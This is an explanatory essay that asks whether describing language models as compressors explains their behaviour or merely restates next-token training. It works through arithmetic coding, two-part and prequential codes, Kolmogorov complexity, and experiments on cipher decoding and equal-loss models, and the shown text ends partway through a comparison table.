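# Does calling language models compressors explain what they do, or only restate how they are trained?

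## What does it mean to call a language model a compressor?

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every fragment of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which their developers first trained to predict the next fragment in an enormous collection of text. Data compression means storing the same information in fewer bits, as a zip program does with a folder of documents. A program that predicts a text well can also store it compactly, and the quantity that developers minimize in training equals, to within a couple of bits, the size of the compressed file that would result.

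Some researchers hold that a language model generalizes, reasons and produces falsehoods as it does because it is a compressor (the compression view). Critics answer that "it compresses" only restates what the developers trained the model to do (the restatement objection). Part of the disagreement comes from the word "compression", which can refer to at least six different quantities, and a model can do very well on one of them and very badly on another.

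### From probabilities to bits

Language models work on tokens rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens using a fixed list of short strings, each typically a common word or a piece of a rarer one. The list for Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023, has 32,000 entries. At each position, the model takes the tokens so far, $x_{<t}$, and returns a probability for every entry on the list. These probabilities sum to one.

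The score for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits. A token given probability 1/2 scores 1 bit, one given 1/4 scores 2 bits, one given 1/1,024 scores 10 bits, and one given probability 1 scores 0. The average score over a text is the log-loss, also called cross-entropy in machine-learning papers. (Most training software uses natural logarithms; dividing its figures by 0.693 converts them to bits.) Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers also known as its weights, to lower this average.

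Now add the costs up instead of averaging them. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, and the product of all the next-token probabilities is the probability of the whole text:

$$-\sum_t \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;=\; -\log_2 \prod_t p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;=\; -\log_2 P(x).$$

The total log-loss therefore depends only on $P(x)$, the probability that the model assigns to the whole text. A text of probability $P$ can be encoded in about $-\log_2 P$ bits. For example, if there are 1,024 equally likely texts, each has probability 1/1,024, and ten binary digits are enough to number them all, which matches $-\log_2(1/1{,}024) = 10$. Real texts are not equally likely, and their probabilities are rarely powers of two, so the general case needs a more sophisticated method.

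### Arithmetic coding by hand

Arithmetic coding gives every possible text its own interval between 0 and 1, with a length equal to the text's probability. It stores a text as the shortest string of binary digits that identifies the text's interval.

In a toy example, the vocabulary has three tokens in the fixed order *the*, *cat*, *sat*, and the message is "the cat sat". The encoder starts with the whole line and narrows it once per token.

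| Token to encode | Model's probabilities for *the*, *cat*, *sat* | Interval after encoding | Width | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *the* | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| *cat* | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.125 to 0.375 | 0.25 | 1 bit |
| *sat* | 0.125, 0.125, 0.75 | 0.1875 to 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.415 bits |

To encode *cat*, for instance, the encoder divides the interval from 0 to 0.5 in proportion to the new probabilities. The lowest quarter goes to *the*, the middle half to *cat* and the top quarter to *sat*, so the encoder keeps the part from 0.125 to 0.375. The last word has probability 0.75, so the final width is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.1875, the model's probability for the whole message.

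Each binary digit selects half of the remaining stretch of the line, with 0 for the lower half and 1 for the upper. The digits 010 narrow it to 0–0.5, then 0.25–0.5, then 0.25–0.375. This last slice lies wholly inside the message's interval, and no slice given by one or two digits does, so the compressed message is 010. Its length is three bits, compared with a summed log-loss of 2.415 bits.

A decoder with the same model reverses the steps. The code 010 stands for the number 0.25, which lies in the stretch for *the*. The decoder then subdivides that stretch using the model's probabilities for what follows *the*, finds 0.25 in the part for *cat*, subdivides again and finds *sat*. It also needs the number of tokens, or a token that marks the end, to stop in the right place.

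A worse model produces a longer file. Suppose the model gave each of the three tokens a probability of 1/3 at every step. The message's interval would then run from about 0.185 to 0.222, and the shortest code inside it would be 00110, which is five bits long. The summed log-loss would be 4.75 bits.

The rounding stays small however long the message is. An interval of width $w$ always contains a complete binary slice of $\lceil -\log_2 w \rceil + 1$ digits, so the code never exceeds the summed log-loss by more than 2 bits. That is two bits for the entire file. A text of a million tokens with a log-loss of 3 bits per token takes at most 3,000,002 bits. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, carry the bound over to averages. For texts from a source $D$ and a model $M$,

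$$\mathbb{E}[\text{code length}] \;\le\; H(D) + KL(D \,\|\, M) + 2.$$

Here $H(D)$, the entropy, measures how unpredictable the source is, and no code can average fewer bits than that. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed when the code uses the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. Training reduces only the second term.

Lowering a language model's log-loss on a body of text is the same operation as lowering the text's code length, which is the number of bits it takes to store the text so that a decoder can recover it exactly. Anyone can therefore use a language model as a compressor. But developers do not normally run an arithmetic coder during training, and a chatbot does not produce a compressed file when it answers a question, so the compression view needs more support than this equivalence.

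Researchers compare models by code length per character or per byte, because loss per token depends on how long the tokens are. Suppose one model has a log-loss of 2.4 bits per token on tokens that average four characters, and another has 2.1 bits per token on tokens that average three. The first model uses 0.6 bits per character and the second uses 0.7, so the first compresses better despite its higher loss per token. For plain English text, the number of bytes is nearly the same as the number of characters.

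### From Shannon to the Hutter Prize

The connection dates from the start of information theory in 1948, when Claude Shannon proved that entropy sets the limit on compression. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that combines all possible computer programs and gives the shorter ones more weight. Practical arithmetic coding came in the 1970s. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) credits it to Pasco, Rissanen and Guazzo, and cites Cleary and Witten for discussing its use with predictive models in 1984. Jorma Rissanen also developed a principle for choosing between statistical models by how short a description of the data they allow. Jürgen Schmidhuber and Stefan Heil were compressing text with neural networks by 1994.

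In 2006 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter launched the Hutter Prize, described in *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, which rewards anyone who beats the record for compressing a fixed extract of Wikipedia. Since 2020 the extract has been enwik9, a file of one billion bytes. Hutter reasons that compression requires finding regularities, that finding them takes something like intelligence, and that file size can be measured exactly, while intelligence is hard to define. The rules count the decompressor as part of the compressed file, so that entrants gain nothing by storing the text in the program, and they also limit memory and running time. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set the record in the prize's table in September 2024, at 110,793,128 bytes, roughly a ninth of the original.

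### Chinchilla against PNG and FLAC

*Language Modeling is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) revived the idea, and its title is the strongest form of the claim. The researchers, mostly from Google DeepMind and including Hutter, attached an arithmetic coder to existing large language models. They mainly tested Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with up to 70 billion parameters, trained on web text, computer code and books. The test data were three one-gigabyte files: enwik9, a set of small grayscale patches cut from photographs, and audiobook recordings. The models received 2,048 bytes at a time, with their weights frozen.

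For comparison, the researchers tested the general-purpose programs gzip and LZMA2, the image format PNG and the audio format FLAC. They also tested small Transformers (the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models) trained only on the first tenth of enwik9. The figures give compressed size as a percentage of the original, and the conventional programs compressed the whole file.

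| Compressor | Wikipedia text | Image patches | Speech | Wikipedia text, weights counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

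A model of text can be expected to compress text, but the paper became famous for its results on images and speech. Its abstract reports that Chinchilla compresses images to 43.4% of their original size and speech to 16.4%. The results table gives higher figures, but both sets beat PNG's 58.5% on images and FLAC's best result of 30.3% on speech. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, in which the model's predictions adjust to patterns in the earlier bytes of each 2,048-byte stretch, although its weights don't change. The small Transformer's results support this explanation. It compresses Wikipedia respectably but more than doubles the size of the images and speech, so the architecture alone does not produce the effect. Chinchilla's output for random bytes, which no method can shrink, was 100.8% of their original size.

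The fact that a language model compressed images and audio better than PNG and FLAC deserves less weight than it usually gets. Those formats were not designed for a gigabyte of tiny grayscale patches or of speech reduced to 8 bits per sample, and even LZMA2, a general-purpose compressor, did slightly better than both.

Delétang and colleagues also did the reverse, using compressors to predict text. Any lossless compressor implies predictions. To get them, one appends each possible next symbol to the text, measures how many bits the compressed file grows by, and gives the symbol a probability of 2 to the minus that number. When they used gzip this way to continue an encyclopedia passage about the House of Lords, the result was near-gibberish, while Chinchilla produced grammatical sentences about peerages.

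Mazor and colleagues have since explained part of the gap. They prove that next-token models and compressors are interchangeable, up to those same 2 bits, when the compressor is monotone, meaning that if one text comes before another alphabetically, so does its code. Arithmetic coding has this property. Without it, the equivalence fails if one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A pseudorandom generator, for instance, stretches a short random seed into a long string that no feasible test can distinguish from a random one. Suppose each file consists of such a string followed by its seed. A compressor can store only the seed and regenerate the string, but a left-to-right predictor has to predict the string before it sees the seed, so it can do no better than guess. "Language modeling is compression" is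 therefore exact as a statement about language models, but the converse, that good compression yields good language modeling, needs an extra condition such as monotonicity.

### Six quantities under one name

Llama 2 has two figures for the same gigabyte of Wikipedia, 8.9% and 1,408.9%, and both are correct. They answer different questions.

**Code length on new text**, which the 8.9% measures, counts only the bits for the text and assumes that sender and receiver already have the model. This is the only sense of compression that is completely determined by the log-loss on that text. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measured it for 80 models on 7,000 samples of newly published writing and code, chosen so that the text was unlikely to be in the models' training data. The best overall score, by Google's Gemma-4-31B, was 6.00% of the original size, or 0.48 bits per byte. The score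 depends on both the model and the text. Gemma compressed C++ code to 3.16% of its original size but English fiction only to 9.17%. RWKV7-G1J, with 13.3 billion parameters, compressed fiction better than the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (9.30% against 9.73%) but Python code worse (4.42% against 4.24%).

**A two-part code** adds the bits for the model to the bits for the text given the model. Llama 2's 7 billion parameters take 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, fourteen times the size of the file, and that is where the other 1,400 percentage points come from. The order of merit turns over as well. With weights counted, the little 3.2-million-parameter Transformer wins at 17.7% and Chinchilla comes last. The two-part code gives the plainest form of the minimum description length principle (MDL), Rissanen's rule that the best model of some data is the one with the shortest total description. As Finzi,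 Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, write it, one picks from a set of candidate models $\mathcal{H}$ the model $H$ that achieves

$$L(x) = \min_{H \in \mathcal{H}} \; \big[\, L(H) - \log_2 P(x \mid H) \,\big],$$

where $L(H)$ is the number of bits for the model. A complicated model has to earn its keep by saving more bits on the data than it costs to describe. The log-loss covers the second term and leaves the first one entirely open: two models with equal losses on a text have equal code lengths for it, and if one has ten times as many parameters, their two-part codes differ enormously.

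We can calculate how much data a model must compress before the space it saves exceeds the size of its weights. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, tested models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series on one megabyte of news from 2026, written a year after the models came out. The smallest, with 600 million parameters, needed 0.80 bits per byte, compared with 2.47 for the conventional compressor zstd. Including the model's weights, at one byte per parameter, raised its total to 4,801 bits per byte. Greene estimates that, with its weights included, the model would overtake zstd at about 2.88 gigabytes of such news.

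The size counted for the weights is partly a matter of choice. Delétang and colleagues counted two bytes per parameter, while Greene counted one. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of two-part codes for neural networks, because someone has to decide how finely to round the parameters, and that decision changes the relative lengths of the two parts.

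A **prequential code** avoids that decision because it never sends the weights. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and the same random seed. The sender encodes the first batch of text using the network's predictions, which are poor at first, and the receiver decodes it. Both then train their copies on that batch. The copies stay identical because they go through the same steps, and the process repeats with the next batch until the text runs out. The total code length is the sum of the losses on each batch before the network trains on it, plus the length of a small program. The sum of the losses is the area under the curve of loss plotted against training progress.

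Two learners with the same final loss can have prequential codes of quite different lengths. Suppose both start at 8 bits per token and end at 2, but one drops after 100 tokens and the other after 500. Over 1,000 tokens, the quick learner's code is 100 × 8 + 900 × 2 = 2,600 bits long, and the slow learner's is 500 × 8 + 500 × 2 = 5,000. Testing only the finished models would show no difference, because both reach 2 bits per token. The prequential code measures the learning, and it is short only if the learner predicts well early, on data it has not yet trained on.

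The savings can be large. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) compressed the labels of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to 4.10 kilobits this way, about 2% of their uncompressed size. Unlike this method, a variational code encodes the weights, at deliberately reduced precision, and it needed six times as many bits.

The idea also works on enwik9, the gigabyte of Wikipedia text used for the Hutter Prize. *tufazip* (He, 2026) compressed it to 105.39 megabytes with a 163-million-parameter Transformer that keeps learning as it encodes. At two bytes per parameter, the model's final weights would take up 326 megabytes, three times the size of the compressed file. The file stores only a 4.33-megabyte starting point for the model, and the decoder repeats the training from there. Downing (2026) reports in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly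 compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* that compressing or decompressing takes two Nvidia B200 processors about a week, well beyond the Hutter Prize's limits. Downing also notes that a dozen hybrid compressors, which do not rely on a neural network alone, can beat this result.

Finzi and colleagues use the same loss curve to estimate how much information the trained weights contain. Their rough estimate is the area between the curve and its final level. In the example above, that gives 600 bits for the quick learner and 3,000 for the slow one, even though both ended up predicting equally well, which is a reason to be cautious about the estimate. Finzi and colleagues call it heuristic, and found it was typically several times larger than the figure from a more rigorous method.

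The **Kolmogorov complexity** of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it and halts, so it doesn't depend on a language model. Switching programming languages changes it by at most a constant, but no algorithm can compute it for every string. The first billion digits of π have a tiny Kolmogorov complexity because a short program generates them all, but a language model that gives each digit a probability of 1/10 needs 3.3 billion bits to encode them. Similarly, the shortest program for a pseudorandom string is little more than the generator and its seed, yet Finzi and colleagues prove that, if the generator is secure, any model that runs in feasible time needs very nearly one bit to encode each bit of output.

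Solomonoff's ideal predictor is the counterpart of this quantity for prediction. It assigns a text $x$ the probability

$$S(x) = \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, q(x),$$

where $q$ ranges over all predictors that a computer could run and $\ell(q)$ is the length in bits of the program for $q$. Since every term in the sum is positive, $S(x)$ is at least as large as any single one of them, and taking logarithms gives

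$$-\log_2 S(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 q(x) + \ell(q).$$

If some program of 10,000 bits predicts a text well, the Solomonoff predictor's total log-loss on that text is at most 10,000 bits higher than the program's, however long the text is. This is the strongest sense in which ideal compression and ideal prediction coincide, but nobody can run the Solomonoff predictor. The claim that training a Transformer approximates this predictor is separate, and a low log-loss on a particular corpus does not establish it.

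**Lossy compression** discards some of the information. All the codes so far have been lossless, so decoding returns the original exactly. Mahoney (2010) counts both kinds as compression in *Data Compression Explained*, and most photographs and music on the internet are stored in lossy formats. People who describe a language model as a compressed copy of the internet, or as a "blurry JPEG" of it, mean lossy compression, with the weights as the compressed file.

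A language model's weights retain only part of its training text, as a rough calculation for Llama 2 shows. Meta trained the model on about two trillion tokens, or roughly 8 terabytes of text. If its 8.9% compression rate on Wikipedia held for all of that text, a lossless copy would consist of 14 gigabytes of weights and about 700 gigabytes of arithmetic code. Somebody who downloads the model gets only the weights. The arithmetic code that would correct every wrong prediction does not exist.

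Rate-distortion theory calculates the minimum error possible with a given number of bits. To apply it, one must first define what counts as an error and how bad each kind of error is. Next-token training supplies one such measure, the loss on the training text, but we can't tell from this loss which facts a model of a given size will keep and which it will garble.

Calling a language model a compressor can also refer to **compression of internal representations**, the claim that a network discards detail about its input from layer to layer. The training loss does not determine whether this happens.

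### Base models and post-trained models

Training and compression are the same thing for a base model, which is trained only to predict text. But almost nobody chats with a base model, because before release developers put the model through post-training, a further stage with different goals, such as following instructions, refusing dangerous requests and solving mathematical problems correctly. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which developers score the model's complete answers and adjust its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

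A post-trained model still returns a probability for every next token, so one can attach an arithmetic coder to it and measure a code length. But when developers train the model with a reward for correct answers, they are no longer minimizing code length, and the reward does not prevent the code for ordinary prose from getting longer. Some post-training does use log-loss on example conversations written by people or other models, which shortens the code for those conversations.

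Tan and colleagues restrict their benchmark to base models for a related reason: compression rates do not capture the ability to follow instructions that post-training adds. But most of the behavior that the compression view is meant to explain has been observed in chatbots. An argument from "training minimizes code length" to how a chatbot reasons, or why it states a falsehood, also has to account for post-training.

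## Is the claim true by definition, and could it still explain something?

The restatement objection starts from the undisputed fact that a model's total log-loss on a text equals the text's code length to within two bits. This is why Delétang and colleagues call ordinary language-model training a maximum-compression objective. But the same holds for every model that assigns probabilities, however crude. For example, a program could record how common each letter is in English and give each letter that probability at every position, whatever came before. With an arithmetic coder attached, this program would be a compressor in the same sense as Chinchilla, storing English in a little over 4 bits per character, about half the usual 8.

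Chinchilla and the letter counter are both compressors, but only Chinchilla can answer a question, so being a compressor can't be what separates them. Defenders of the compression view will answer that degree matters, and a large model does compress text several times better. But compressing a text better just means having a lower log-loss on it. "Models reason because they compress text very well" then means that models reason because their loss is very low, and the critic asks what the word "compress" adds.

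In Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a candidate doctor why opium makes people sleep. They applaud when he answers that it has a "dormitive virtue", a power of causing sleep, which only restates the effect. "The model predicts text well because it compresses text well" has the same flaw. But researchers could discover that "The model solves equations because it compresses text well" is false, because the definition of log-loss doesn't mention solving equations. A critic can fairly say only that replacing "compresses" with "predicts" wouldn't change whether this second claim is true.

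That substitution is easy to try on the best-known argument for the view, which comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. As Queloz and Beckmann (2026) report in *Why We Care About Understanding*, Sutskever asks us to imagine a model predicting the end of a detective story. To name the culprit reliably, the model needs some grasp of the facts, lies and motives in the plot. Sutskever concludes both that anyone who compresses data really well "must extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it" and that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality behind the token. Whether or not the argument succeeds, it is about prediction and does not depend on codes or file sizes.

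### One direction is easy and the other is false

The claim that a language model is a compressor is close to true by definition. The converse, that a good compressor is a good language model, is false in general if what most cryptographers believe is correct. Mazor and colleagues address both claims with their results on monotone compressors, whose codes keep texts in alphabetical order. Arithmetic coding is enough to turn a predictor into a compressor. Turning a monotone compressor into a predictor takes more work, and the proof shows why the order matters.

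Mazor and colleagues begin by feeding random bits to the compressor's decoder. Flip a coin repeatedly, write down the results as 0s and 1s, stop as soon as they spell out a valid code, and decode it. (No code is the beginning of another, so the stopping point is never ambiguous.) A text with a 10-bit code comes out at least once in 1,024 tries on average, because that is the chance that the first ten flips match its code. In general,

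$$P(x) \ge 2^{-\text{len}(\text{Enc}(x))}, \quad\text{so}\quad -\log_2 P(x) \le \text{len}(\text{Enc}(x)),$$

where $\text{Enc}(x)$ is the compressor's code for the text $x$. Random decoding thus defines a probability for every text, and the log-loss under those probabilities never exceeds the compressor's code length.

Random decoding produces whole texts, but a language model also has to supply the probability of each next token. Alphabetical order puts all the texts that begin with "the cat" together. If the compressor preserves this order, the coin-flip sequences that decode to those texts form one unbroken block. A binary search quickly finds the two ends of the block, and the block's size gives the probability of "the cat". Dividing by the probability of "the" gives the probability of *cat* after *the*. If the compressor didn't preserve order, the sequences could be scattered among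 an enormous number of others.

This conversion also avoids an error that builds up in the one Delétang and colleagues used with gzip. Compressed files grow by whole numbers of bits, so the weight their method gives each candidate token is always a power of two. If the true probabilities of two symbols are 0.6 and 0.4, the closest probabilities such weights can give are 2/3 and 1/3. This adds 0.014 bits per symbol, or about 14,000 bits over a million symbols. The order-preserving construction works from one distribution over complete texts, so its error occurs only once.

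For compressors that do not preserve order, the equivalence depends on whether one-way functions exist. Such a function $f$ is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, which means that, for every efficient algorithm $A$ and a random input $x$ of $n$ bits,

$$\Pr[\,f(A(f(x))) = f(x)\,] \le \varepsilon(n),$$

where $\varepsilon(n)$ eventually becomes smaller than 1 divided by any polynomial in $n$. The algorithm does not have to find the original $x$; any input with the same output would do. Multiplying two large primes is the textbook candidate, because multiplication is quick and nobody has published an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. No one has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle the famous question of whether P equals NP.

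If one-way functions exist, cryptographers can build a pseudorandom generator $g$, and files that consist of a pseudorandom string $g(x)$ followed by its seed $x$ show how large the gap between compression and left-to-right prediction can be. If the seed has 1,000 random bits and the string has 2,000, a compressor can store just the seed. Its 1,000-bit code equals the entropy of the source, so no compressor could do better. An efficient left-to-right predictor needs nearly 2,000 bits for $g(x)$ alone. If it needed many fewer, its loss could be used to tell $g(x)$ from coin flips, which a secure generator rules out. The gap grows in proportion to the length of the seed. If one-way functions do not exist, any efficient compressor yields an approximately equally good predictor, whether or not the bits are predicted in order.

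Passages like this, such as a textbook line that gives a large product and then its prime factors, make up a negligible part of a training corpus, so the result is hardly relevant to how well models predict Wikipedia. It matters more for arguments that start from ideal compression, such as Kolmogorov complexity, and end with a claim about language models. These arguments need a further premise, because the shortest description of a text may use structure that no efficient left-to-right predictor can find. Researchers can also pursue compression without any next-token training on a corpus. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) does this for puzzles made of colored grids and tries to approximate the best possible compressor directly with a neural network.

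### What an equivalence can still add

Two descriptions of the same thing can differ in what people can do with them. A circle of radius $r$ centered at the origin is the set of points at distance $r$ from the origin, and also the set of solutions of $x^2 + y^2 = r^2$. These descriptions are equivalent, but translating geometry into equations let mathematicians prove that no ruler-and-compass construction can trisect every angle, which people had been trying to do for two thousand years.

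The link between prediction and compression has brought in theorems too. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of language-model theory, discuss one by Zakerinia and colleagues, about a system that learns $n$ related tasks from $m$ examples of each. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R \;\le\; \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ell \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2mn}}.$$

$R$ is the average error on new examples, $\hat{R}$ is the error on the training examples, and $\ell$ is the number of bits needed to encode the models for all the tasks together. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. With a million examples in total and $\delta = 0.05$, models that fit in 10,000 bits have an error on new examples at most about 0.06 above their training error. For models that need a million bits, that limit rises to 0.59. Tasks that share structure have a shorter joint code,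 so the theorem gives a reason why learning them together should help.

But $\ell$ is the length of the *models*, which can't be inferred from a model's log-loss on a text. The theorem is informative because it uses a sense of compression that next-token training does not determine. It doesn't make the compression view informative if "compression" means only "low loss".

*Know Your Limits*, a 2025 paper, gives an example much closer to the loss itself. It proves that a model generalizes worse if training pushes its loss below the entropy of its training data. On new text, no model's average loss can be lower than the entropy of the source, so a training loss below that level reflects accidents of the particular sample. Compression helped people find this idea, since entropy came into the subject through the theory of codes. But it isn't needed to state the idea, because one can prove, without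 mentioning codes, that expected log-loss never falls below entropy.

Results can also transfer in the other direction. Cryptographers use next-bit pseudoentropy to measure how unpredictable each next bit of a source looks to every efficient algorithm. They already knew that a source which resists compression has high pseudoentropy, and that the converse fails if one-way functions exist. Mazor and colleagues consider only order-preserving compressors, and for these their equivalence gives the converse to within 2 bits, which a change of vocabulary alone would not have done.

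Another reply appeals to unification. Some philosophers of science, including Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher, hold that we understand the world better when fewer independent assumptions account for more of it. Delétang and colleagues make a case of this kind. If the compressed size includes the model's weights, the size of the data set limits how large a model is worth using. Tokenization is an earlier round of compression that seldom shortens the final code but fits more text into the model's context window. Facts about model size and tokenizers that engineers had learned separately then fit into one framework.

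The value of using one idea to explain many behaviors depends on how many extra assumptions each explanation needs. Queloz and Beckmann discuss a cautionary case from logic. In 1913 Henry Sheffer showed that a single connective, "not both", can replace *and*, *or*, *not*, *if* and the rest. This leaves only one basic symbol, but "A or B" becomes "not both (not both A and A) and (not both B and B)", and longer statements become unreadable. The reduction is a real discovery about logic but a poor tool for everyday reasoning. Similarly, using "compression" as the one explanation for generalization, reasoning and hallucination would only seem simpler if every behavior needed its own extra assumptions about data, architecture and post-training.

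### "Just" a predictor, "just" a compressor

The restatement objection is easy to confuse with the much stronger claim that language models can't reason *because* they only predict the next token. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this kind of argument the Redescription Fallacy. A critic describes a system in less abstract terms, such as statistics, linear algebra, or next-token prediction, and concludes that it can't have some cognitive capacity. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony, because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think, because it is a collection of firing neurons. The conclusion follows only if the critic also has evidence that a system fitting that description can't have the capacity.

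If a model only counts letters, its probabilities never depend on the preceding text, so it would respond to every question in the same way. The description "it only counts letters" therefore rules out reasoning. "It only predicts the next token" and "it only compresses" don't rule it out, because both cover every procedure for arriving at the prediction, including whatever a person would do to finish a proof.

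The reverse fallacy, that a model understands because it compresses, is at least as common. Queloz and Beckmann illustrate the error with Johannes Kepler, who compressed Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions into three laws. A stenographer could also have compressed the tables by rewriting them in shorthand. Only Kepler's laws predict where Venus will be next month, although the shorthand might work for other catalogs in the same notation. Queloz and Beckmann call compression "promiscuous" because very different regularities can shorten the same data, and some of them belong to the notation rather than to the planets. Even within language, counts of which words follow which capture something about English, but a grammar captures a good deal more.

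So we can know that a model compresses text without knowing which regularities it uses. Millière and Buckner similarly conclude that a model's architecture, training objective, size and data are often not enough to work out what it can do, and that researchers have to examine how the trained model behaves and what happens inside it.

### Predictions from the training objective alone

Knowing what problem a system solves often doesn't explain enough about it, but sometimes it explains a great deal. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that we can study any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures that approximate that solution, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry them out. Marr's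 example was a cash register, which has to follow the rules of arithmetic. From that fact we can work out a lot about the register without opening the case, for instance that the total does not depend on the order of the items.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) places the training objective at the computational level. It compares the objective to aerodynamics, which constrains every bird, although some species flap and others soar. This approach suits language models because the objective is one of the few things about them that people wrote down. It is also the best reply to the charge that calling a model a compressor only restates how developers trained it, because how they trained it may explain quite a lot about what it does.

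McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested how much. (Autoregression is another name for next-token prediction.) They reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text would carry traces of that task into jobs where probability ought to be irrelevant, such as decoding a cipher. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given an input satisfies

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \;\propto\; P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\, P(\text{output}).$$

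Only one sentence fits a message in cipher, so the first factor would settle the answer if the model gave every wrong candidate a probability of exactly zero. A trained network rarely does, so the second factor, how common the output is in general, can change the answer. Suppose the correct decoding is an odd sentence with a general probability of $10^{-30}$, and the model estimates its fit to the message at 0.9. A familiar but wrong sentence has a general probability of $10^{-24}$ and an estimated fit of only 0.0001. The products are $9 \times 10^{-31}$ and $10^{-28}$, so the wrong sentence scores about 110 times higher. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if the models did this calculation, not that they actually do it.

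The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading models, on eleven tasks. One was decoding rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. They took 100 sentences from an online news service, made less likely versions by swapping in improbable words of the same length, and shuffled the result to make very unlikely ones. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the high-probability sentences and 13% of the low-probability ones. It reversed lists of words with 97% accuracy when the answer was a likely sentence and 53% when it wasn't. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 and 17% of the time when there were 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

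The frequency of the task also mattered. Rot-13, which is popular in online forums for hiding spoilers, is about 60 times more common in internet text than rot-2, which shifts letters by two places. The two ciphers can be decoded by the same steps, but both models did much worse on rot-2. In one example with a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Difficulty with spelling doesn't explain such failures, since GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of the single-token words in a test set.

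The pull towards likely answers supports the argument better than the gap between ciphers does, because it is more specific to a system that estimates the probability of text. Almost any system that learns from examples does better on tasks with more examples, so the gap reflects the training data as much as the objective. McCoy and colleagues predict that some cases will be harder than others, but they don't claim that language models can't do the hard ones.

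Later models can do many of these tasks. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in preview in September 2024, to work through a problem at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that most of the gap between common and rare tasks had closed. o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, against 100% for first letters. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Some tasks that it solved about equally well also took different amounts of work, and it used far more tokens on the rare cipher than on the common one. When the researchers made sorting harder by choosing words that all began with *i*, o1 again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. They conclude that one has to consider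 every kind of training a system has had, which for o1 includes the reward for correct answers.

*How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different task, restoring scrambled expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Models recovered 30.2% of common expressions exactly, 19.5% of less common ones and 9.9% of rare ones. The way the characters were scrambled also affected accuracy.

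The reasoning behind these experiments doesn't involve compression. In the cipher example above, the odd sentence would take about 100 bits to store and the familiar one about 80, so we could say that models lean towards answers with short codes, but that is the same prediction in different units. The restatement objection is right about this case. Even so, researchers used the training objective to work out where to look for errors that nobody would have expected from a system able to pass school exams.

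### Two models with the same loss

The equal-loss test checks whether the compression view ever adds more than a change of units. It compares two models that have the same log-loss on the same text. If the view correctly predicts that they will behave differently, and in which direction, it has content that "the model minimizes next-token loss" lacks.

Models with equal loss can differ in what they predict well. Suppose Sutskever's detective novel is 100,000 tokens long and a model averages 2 bits per token, for a total of 200,000 bits. When the detective names the murderer, a model that splits its probability equally among eight suspects needs 3 bits to encode the name, while one that puts nearly all its probability on the right suspect needs almost none. Solving the crime saves 3 bits in 200,000, and another model could save as many by predicting commas slightly better. Sutskever's argument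 concerns a model that has made every such saving, which no existing model has done. Real models with equal losses can also transfer differently to new tasks.

Models with equal loss on a text also have equal code lengths for it, so code length on that text can't pass the test. The compression view has to rely on another sense of "compression."

| Sense of compression | Does the log-loss on a text settle it? | Can it separate two models with equal loss? |
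|---|---|---|
| Code length of that text | Yes, to within 2 bits | No |
| Two-part code | Only the part for the data | Yes, if one model takes fewer bits to describe |
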